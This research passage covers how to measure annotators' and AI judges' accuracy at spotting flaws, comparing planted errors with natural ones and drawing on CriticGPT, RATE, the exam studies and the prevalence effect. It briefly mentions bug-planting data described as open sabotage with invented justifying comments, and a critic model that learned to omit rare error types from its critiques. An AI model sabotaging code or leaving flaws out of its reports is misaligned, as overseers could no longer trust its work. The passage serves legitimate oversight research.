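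A staircase is useful when the experimenter wants one number per annotator, such as the smallest gap that person can detect fairly reliably. It requires a finely graded series of quality levels with reference labels ready in advance, so it suits compressed images better than natural pairs that an expert has not yet labeled.

A staircase is a poor way to measure the whole curve, because most of the judgments cluster around one gap. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, suggest that a full curve may take more than 100 trials at each of at least five well-chosen levels. In simulations, they also found that short staircases overestimate the smallest detectable difference, and that lapses increase the overestimate. Another simulation study, *Psychophysics with children*, found that fitting a curve to all the answers afterwards gave less biased estimates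 than averaging the points where the staircase changed direction.

Lee tested a different adaptive scheme, which collects a few judgments on every type of prompt and then puts the remaining judgments into the types with the largest margins. Replaying existing human votes, Lee found no gain on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%. This scheme would also distort an accuracy curve, because it concentrates judgments on the prompts where people's preferences are clearest.

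For most preference studies, a pilot followed by one adjustment is enough. The pilot shows roughly the gap at which accuracy reaches 80% to 85%. The experimenter can then add pairs around that gap to measure k, while keeping some very easy pairs to measure λ and enough close pairs of both kinds to measure β. The experimenter should choose the new pairs using gaps measured beforehand, so that annotators' mistakes don't affect which pairs count as close.

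## Where constructed pairs differ from natural ones

Much of the evidence on accuracy curves comes from constructed pairs, but developers need to know how accurate annotators are on natural ones. A curve measured on constructed pairs applies to natural pairs only if both kinds are equally hard to judge at the same quality gap. Several differences between them can affect difficulty, and some raise accuracy while others lower it.

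### Unusual error types

Experimenters tend to plant errors that are easy to describe and insert, but many of the errors language models make are neither. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, sorted 333 faulty pieces of code from three early code-writing models into ten patterns. The most common label was misinterpretation (20.8%), where the code did something other than what the prompt asked for, followed by code that failed only on unusual inputs (15.3%). Syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, made up only 6.1%.

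*DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to plant bugs in correct solutions to programming puzzles, drawing on a fixed list of bug types such as missing colons and unclosed strings. Of the 2,035 programs with a single bug, 761 (37%) had a syntax error. The list omits misinterpretation of the puzzle, which is hard to plant in a correct solution because most of the program would have to change.

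To test whether their planted bugs were realistic, Tian and colleagues had two AI judges compare them with bugs from an older collection based on real-world programming. GPT-4 chose the planted bug as more likely to occur in practice in 57% of comparisons, and Claude 3 Sonnet did so in 53%. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 had written the planted bugs. Each comparison was also between bugs of the same type, so the test couldn't show whether the mix of types was realistic.

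*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) is a better test because it holds the task constant. It uses 42 hardware designs, each with a correct version, a version with a bug that a language model made on its own, and a version with one operator changed on purpose. Twelve AI judges saw one version at a time and said whether it was correct. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 judgments (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that natural bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

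The gap was wider in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested an automatic score for deciding when to withhold an AI system's answer to a database question. Where detection depended on an AI judge, the score withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system produced on its own. The 70% to 90% rate partly reflects a general tendency to withhold answers, since the score had already withheld about a third to two-fifths of the same answers before anyone planted an error.

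In both studies, AI judges were more accurate on planted errors than on natural ones. Unusually subtle planted errors can instead make judges look less accurate. The size of the bias also depends on the source of the planted errors, as Li and colleagues found when they switched to a second model.

One way to get more realistic errors is to collect those a model makes by accident. In *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), people found bugs less realistic when a model had edited code in order to break it than when a model had tried to rewrite working code and made a mistake. *BugPilot* (2025) collected bugs that arose while a model was adding features to a program, and these were spread more evenly across bug types than earlier planted bugs. But the experimenter can't choose the type or severity of an accidental error, and the model may not make one at all.

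### Quality dimensions that move together

An experimenter who asks a model for a worse response usually gets one that is worse in several ways. The lower-level legal documents in *JudgmentBench*, for example, were also shorter. Such pairs are easier to judge because an annotator who notices any one of the faults will choose correctly. In natural pairs, one response may be more accurate and the other clearer. If each of two qualities is worth 0.8 logits, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an accuracy of 83% when both favour the same response, and an even split between annotators when they conflict.

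Planted errors avoid this problem, but because the two responses are otherwise the same, annotators never have to weigh the error against a strength elsewhere in the response, as they often would in a natural pair. Accuracy is therefore likely to be too high here as well.

Exam researchers have measured how much individual features of a script matter by changing one while keeping the total mark the same. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) used 40 physical education scripts by English students of about 16. Volunteers copied out each script by hand with changes to one of four features, ten scripts per feature. Ten examiners then ranked the scripts in packs of four, and each examiner saw only one version of any script.

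The design builds on an earlier experiment in which six examiners ranked 40 chemistry scripts. Some of the changes in that experiment affected the profile of marks (which questions the student earned them on). Both exams were marked out of 60, and the table converts the shifts in judged quality into marks.

| Change to the script, with the total mark unchanged | Chemistry | Physical education |
|---|---|---|
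| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −2.1 | −5.2 |
| Handwriting that is easier to read | not tested | +4.7 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Neater appearance | not tested | +1.0 |
| More marks from questions on core chemistry | +1.6 | not tested |
| More marks from hard questions, fewer from easy ones | +1.4 | not tested |

Replacing wrong answers with blanks lowered a student's physical education score by about five marks, although the wrong answers had earned nothing. That result is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.026). The handwriting result is borderline (p = 0.054), and one examiner wrote afterwards, "I tried to ignore quality of handwriting." The effects of spelling and appearance in physical education could easily be zero.

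A five-mark shift is large. In Gill and Bramley's study, physics examiners were about 80% accurate when two scripts were six marks apart. If blanks lower a script's apparent quality by five marks, examiners will see that script as roughly equal to a complete one that scored five marks lower. They would then pick the higher-scoring script only about half the time, even though a five-mark gap suggests an easy pair.

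These examiners penalised missing answers, while the AI judges in earlier experiments often overlooked omissions. The examiners probably noticed them because an exam paper has a visible space for each answer. A chatbot's response doesn't show a gap where a warning is missing, so the exam results probably don't apply to omissions in ordinary text.

### Near-identical texts

When an experimenter changes one sentence in a copy of a response, an annotator can find the changed sentence by comparing the two texts, and then has to judge only that sentence. Two natural responses may share no sentences, so the annotator has to check each claim without knowing where the important difference is.

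In Thurstone's law, r is the correlation between people's impressions of two texts, and it is higher when the texts are nearly identical. With dispersions of 1 and the quality gap held at 0.95, increasing r from 0 to 0.8 reduces the noise in the comparison from 1.41 to 0.63 and raises accuracy from 75% to 93%.

Mahmud found that most AI judges did better when they compared the correct and faulty versions of a hardware design side by side. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified both versions correctly on 94% of designs when shown them separately. When shown them together, it chose the correct version in both orders on 98%. But the weaker judges often changed their answer when the order of the two versions changed.

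A hurried annotator, however, may not notice that two long texts differ by one number, and may call them a tie or pick at random. Near-identical texts therefore probably raise accuracy more for annotators who read closely than for those who skim, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

In the exam experiments, examiners did not directly compare the two versions of a script. In physical education, no examiner saw both versions. In chemistry, the examiners saw the second version in a later round, with a new label, and nobody had told them there were two. The researchers compared each version with other scripts and calculated the difference from the two versions' positions on the scale. An experimenter could do the same with chatbot responses by pairing the sound and flawed versions each with a third response. This takes more judgments than a direct comparison, because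 each version's position has its own sampling error.

### Traces left by the editing model

Language models that plant errors may leave other signs of the change. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, rates each bug's realism from 1 to 5. The examples rated 1 are open sabotage, with invented comments to justify it. An annotator could reject such code from the comments alone. Tian and colleagues removed programs whose comments revealed the bug.

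Subtler traces can bias accuracy in either direction. If the edited sentence doesn't fit the style around it, annotators may find the error too easily. But if the model also corrects the spelling or smooths the prose, the flawed version may look better than the original, and accuracy will be too low.

The exam researchers had a similar problem, because a volunteer's handwriting doesn't look like the student's. For every feature except handwriting itself, the same volunteer copied out both the original and the altered script, so neither version stood out. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea for text that a language model has rewritten, but it tests reward models rather than people.

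In one test, they measured whether a reward model cares if a film review starts with a vowel, which it shouldn't. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did start with one. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start the other way and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. Finally, they had it rewrite the new version to reverse the first change. For one review, the scores were as follows:

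| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because GPT-4o has corrected the typing errors in both. For a response that has the attribute in question, the two estimates are

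single rewrite: R(original) − R(rewrite)

RATE: R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite)

where R is the reward. Reber and colleagues prove that the second estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the model's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the reward is a sum of two parts:

R = f(attribute, features the model leaves alone) + g(features the model may change)

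Both rewrites then have the same average value of g, so it cancels and leaves only the effect of the attribute. Comparing a single rewrite with the original doesn't cancel g, because the original has its own value. With more typing errors, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to it.

The method gave a much smaller estimate of length's effect on leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short responses had. The paper concludes that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. It didn't study human annotators' choices, so the question remains open for them.

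To use RATE for an accuracy curve, an experimenter could have a model insert an error into a sound response and then repair the error. Annotators would compare the flawed rewrite with the repaired one. The cost is modest, since Reber and colleagues spent roughly $60 rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice.

The two assumptions are less likely to hold here than in the vowel test. A model may well add an explanation when it repairs an error but not when it plants one, which would tend to make the sound response longer. Errors and style may also interact, as Hosking and colleagues found with assertive wording. If they do, the effect of an error depends on the rewriting model's style. The experimenter also has to check that the repair worked, or the reference label may be wrong.

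### High error rates and the prevalence effect

A study that plants errors may put one in every pair, and annotators soon learn to look for them. Natural errors are less common. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about 20% of ordinary responses. At a rate of 20%, 32% of random pairs would have an error in exactly one response, and 64% would have none.

Psychologists have studied how the frequency of a target affects how well people find it, for example in X-ray images of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

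*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated *sensitivity* (how well people tell targets from other things) from the *criterion* (how much evidence people need before they report a target). When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity did not clearly change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

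With sensitivity d′ and criterion c, the standard formulas are

miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

false alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)

where Φ is again the share of a normal curve below the given value. If d′ is 2.5 and c is 0, people miss 11% of targets and report a target in 11% of the images without one. If c rises to 0.7, they miss 29% and raise false alarms in only 3%, although they can see just as well as before.

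Suppose annotators check each response for errors in this way and guess at random if they find none. Ignoring false alarms, their accuracy would be 95% with the looser criterion and 85% with the stricter one. If they chose the longer response instead of guessing, their accuracy on pairs where the flawed response is longer would be 89% and 71%, respectively. An accuracy curve from a set full of errors would then overstate accuracy on ordinary work, especially on incongruent pairs.

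There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in preference labelling. An annotator who picks the less suspicious of two responses doesn't use a criterion, so a shift in the criterion wouldn't change the choice. Also, in most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, only 2% to 5% of images contained a target, whereas factual errors were much more common in Hosking and colleagues' responses.

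Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people were told after each image whether they had been right. They describe sorting tasks without feedback in which the effect reversed, and people put more things in a category once clear examples became rare. Preference annotators often get no immediate feedback, so they might start to treat small flaws as serious errors when serious errors are rare. Correcting annotators after every test item may have the opposite effect.

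According to *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, people pay less attention when they rarely find anything. If this is right, a study with an error in every pair will also underestimate the lapse rate in ordinary work.

The simplest precaution is to mix constructed pairs into ordinary work at a realistic rate, but this requires many more judgments. An experimenter who wants 300 judgments of planted errors at a rate of 5% has to collect 6,000 in total. Training annotators first on a batch full of errors is an alternative, but it can change how they judge. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets later but also raised false alarms.

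### Inserted and detected bugs at OpenAI

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, reports an early comparison of planted and natural errors in preference data. The researchers trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule.

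The inserted bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones from ordinary labelling, where the first annotator had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average.

The more severe bugs here were also harder to spot, whereas researchers who fit an accuracy curve assume they are easier. If a researcher pooled the two sets and plotted accuracy against severity, accuracy could fall as severity rose, because the contractors had deliberately made the inserted bugs hard to see.

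The natural set held only bugs that someone had already noticed, so it underrepresented hard ones, and the result doesn't show that inserted bugs are harder than natural bugs in general. Suppose half of all natural bugs are easy, with an 80% chance that a reviewer notices them, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A reviewer would catch 50% of them. But 80% of the bugs that a first reviewer caught would be easy, so a second reviewer would catch 68% of those bugs. A set of inserted bugs with a detection rate of 60% would then look harder than the natural set but be easier than natural bugs as a whole.

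McAleese and colleagues also found evidence that annotators had overlooked errors. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that one annotator had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, other people reviewed the response alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second annotators who re-rated "flawless" responses without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only responses that CriticGPT had flagged, and a persuasive critique can mislead people. Still, a natural set built from first annotators' complaints would have left these responses out.

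Mahmud avoided this kind of selection by using simulation to find the natural bugs, so no reviewer had to notice them first. In that set, the natural bugs were harder than the planted ones. OpenAI's result may differ because of the selection, because the contractors tried to make their bugs subtle, or both.

A judge trained on planted errors can also pick up their unusual mix of error types. McAleese and colleagues report that a version of CriticGPT learned to omit from its critiques many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

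### Checking whether results carry over

An experimenter can start by comparing constructed and natural pairs on easily measured features, such as error type, length difference and the share of words the two responses have in common. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) did this for 16,000 programs with bugs planted to resemble students' mistakes in the programming language Prolog. For most types of bug, the share among planted bugs was within 2 percentage points of the share among students' bugs. The comparison also showed which types were planted too often or too rarely. For example, the wrong name for a predicate (a basic unit of a Prolog program) accounted for 9.4% of the students' bugs and 12.7% of the planted ones.

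If constructed pairs differ from natural ones only in how common each error type is, the experimenter can weight the accuracy for each type by its share of natural errors. Reweighting can't help with types that the constructed set lacks. The natural mix of errors also changes as models improve. Among the three models that Tambon and colleagues studied, the most common error was misinterpreting the task for the two weaker models and failing on unusual inputs for the strongest.

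Results from constructed errors may not carry over to natural ones, even when the error types closely match. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), nearly all of 100 natural arithmetic errors also appeared among about 100,000 planted ones, yet training on the planted errors did not teach models to correct themselves.

A more general check is to train a classifier to tell constructed responses from natural ones. The classifier can pick up differences that nobody thought to measure. McAleese and colleagues trained models to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the inserted bugs left no obvious traces, but performance improved steadily with model size.

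The larger models' success is hard to interpret, because a classifier can recognise altered code either by traces of editing or by the bug itself. To separate the two, an experimenter could have the same editors make harmless changes to some responses. If a classifier can tell those from untouched responses, the editing has left traces. The weaker the classifier, the more likely it is to miss such traces, so the experimenter should use a strong one.

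The most direct check is to fit the curve to constructed pairs and test its predictions on natural ones. Experts rate the quality gap in a sample of natural pairs, and the experimenter compares the predicted accuracy with the annotators' measured accuracy in each stratum. The same experts should rate both kinds of pair without knowing which is which, so that a gap of 1 means the same thing for both. In this invented example, the curve fitted to the constructed pairs had a sensitivity of 1, a length weight of 0.6 and a lapse rate of 4%.

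| Natural pairs | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1, longer response better | 82% | 88% |
| Gap of 1, shorter response better | 59% | 48% |
| Gap of 2, longer response better | 91% | 94% |
| Gap of 2, shorter response better | 79% | 70% |

Annotators were more accurate than predicted when the longer response was better and less accurate than predicted when it wasn't, so length must matter more to them in natural pairs. A length weight of 1.1 would fit the measurements. If accuracy had been lower than predicted in every row, lower sensitivity or more lapses would be more likely explanations, although errors in the experts' gap ratings could produce a similar pattern.

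*DataTrace* (2026) includes a small comparison of this kind, in which three AI models had to find the causes of faults in data pipelines.

| AI model | Correct cause, planted faults | Correct cause, natural faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |

The three models ranked in the same order on planted and natural faults, although the two sets shared no fault types. A match like this would happen by chance one time in six. The scores themselves did not transfer, since the two better models scored about 26 points higher on natural faults. The natural set had only ten incidents, so the exact figures are uncertain, but planted faults evidently aren't always easier.

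### The case for construction

A natural pair's reference label comes from someone's judgment, unless an objective test can determine which response is better. This is a serious limitation when errors are subtle. Suppose experts choose the better response in only 60% of a difficult set of pairs. If annotators were scored against one expert's choices, an annotator who was always right would get 60%, and one who guessed would get 50%. If the experimenter had planted the errors, the same two annotators would score 100% and 50%.

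Construction is therefore the only general way to label pairs in advance when experts would also misjudge them. Those pairs matter most when developers want to know whether annotators can still supervise models whose mistakes few people can see. McAleese and colleagues give similar reasons for planting bugs. Their contractors could struggle to verify obscure claims in a critique or to notice what it had missed. They agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they could check both against a description of an inserted bug.

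Objective tests can sometimes label natural pairs too, without relying on contractors or experts. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues paired solutions that passed a programming contest problem's tests with solutions that failed them. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which solution in a pair was correct, without running the code, and their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. However, the researchers had to sample many solutions to find pairs that people struggled with, and no such tests exist for legal advice or most medical questions.

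Even a test suite can mislabel natural code. Mahmud inspected 120 pairs of hardware designs and found six in which the "faulty" version worked correctly and had failed only because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for half the bugs the AI judges seemed to have missed. An experimenter who plants a bug in a working design at least knows what changed and can check whether the change matters.
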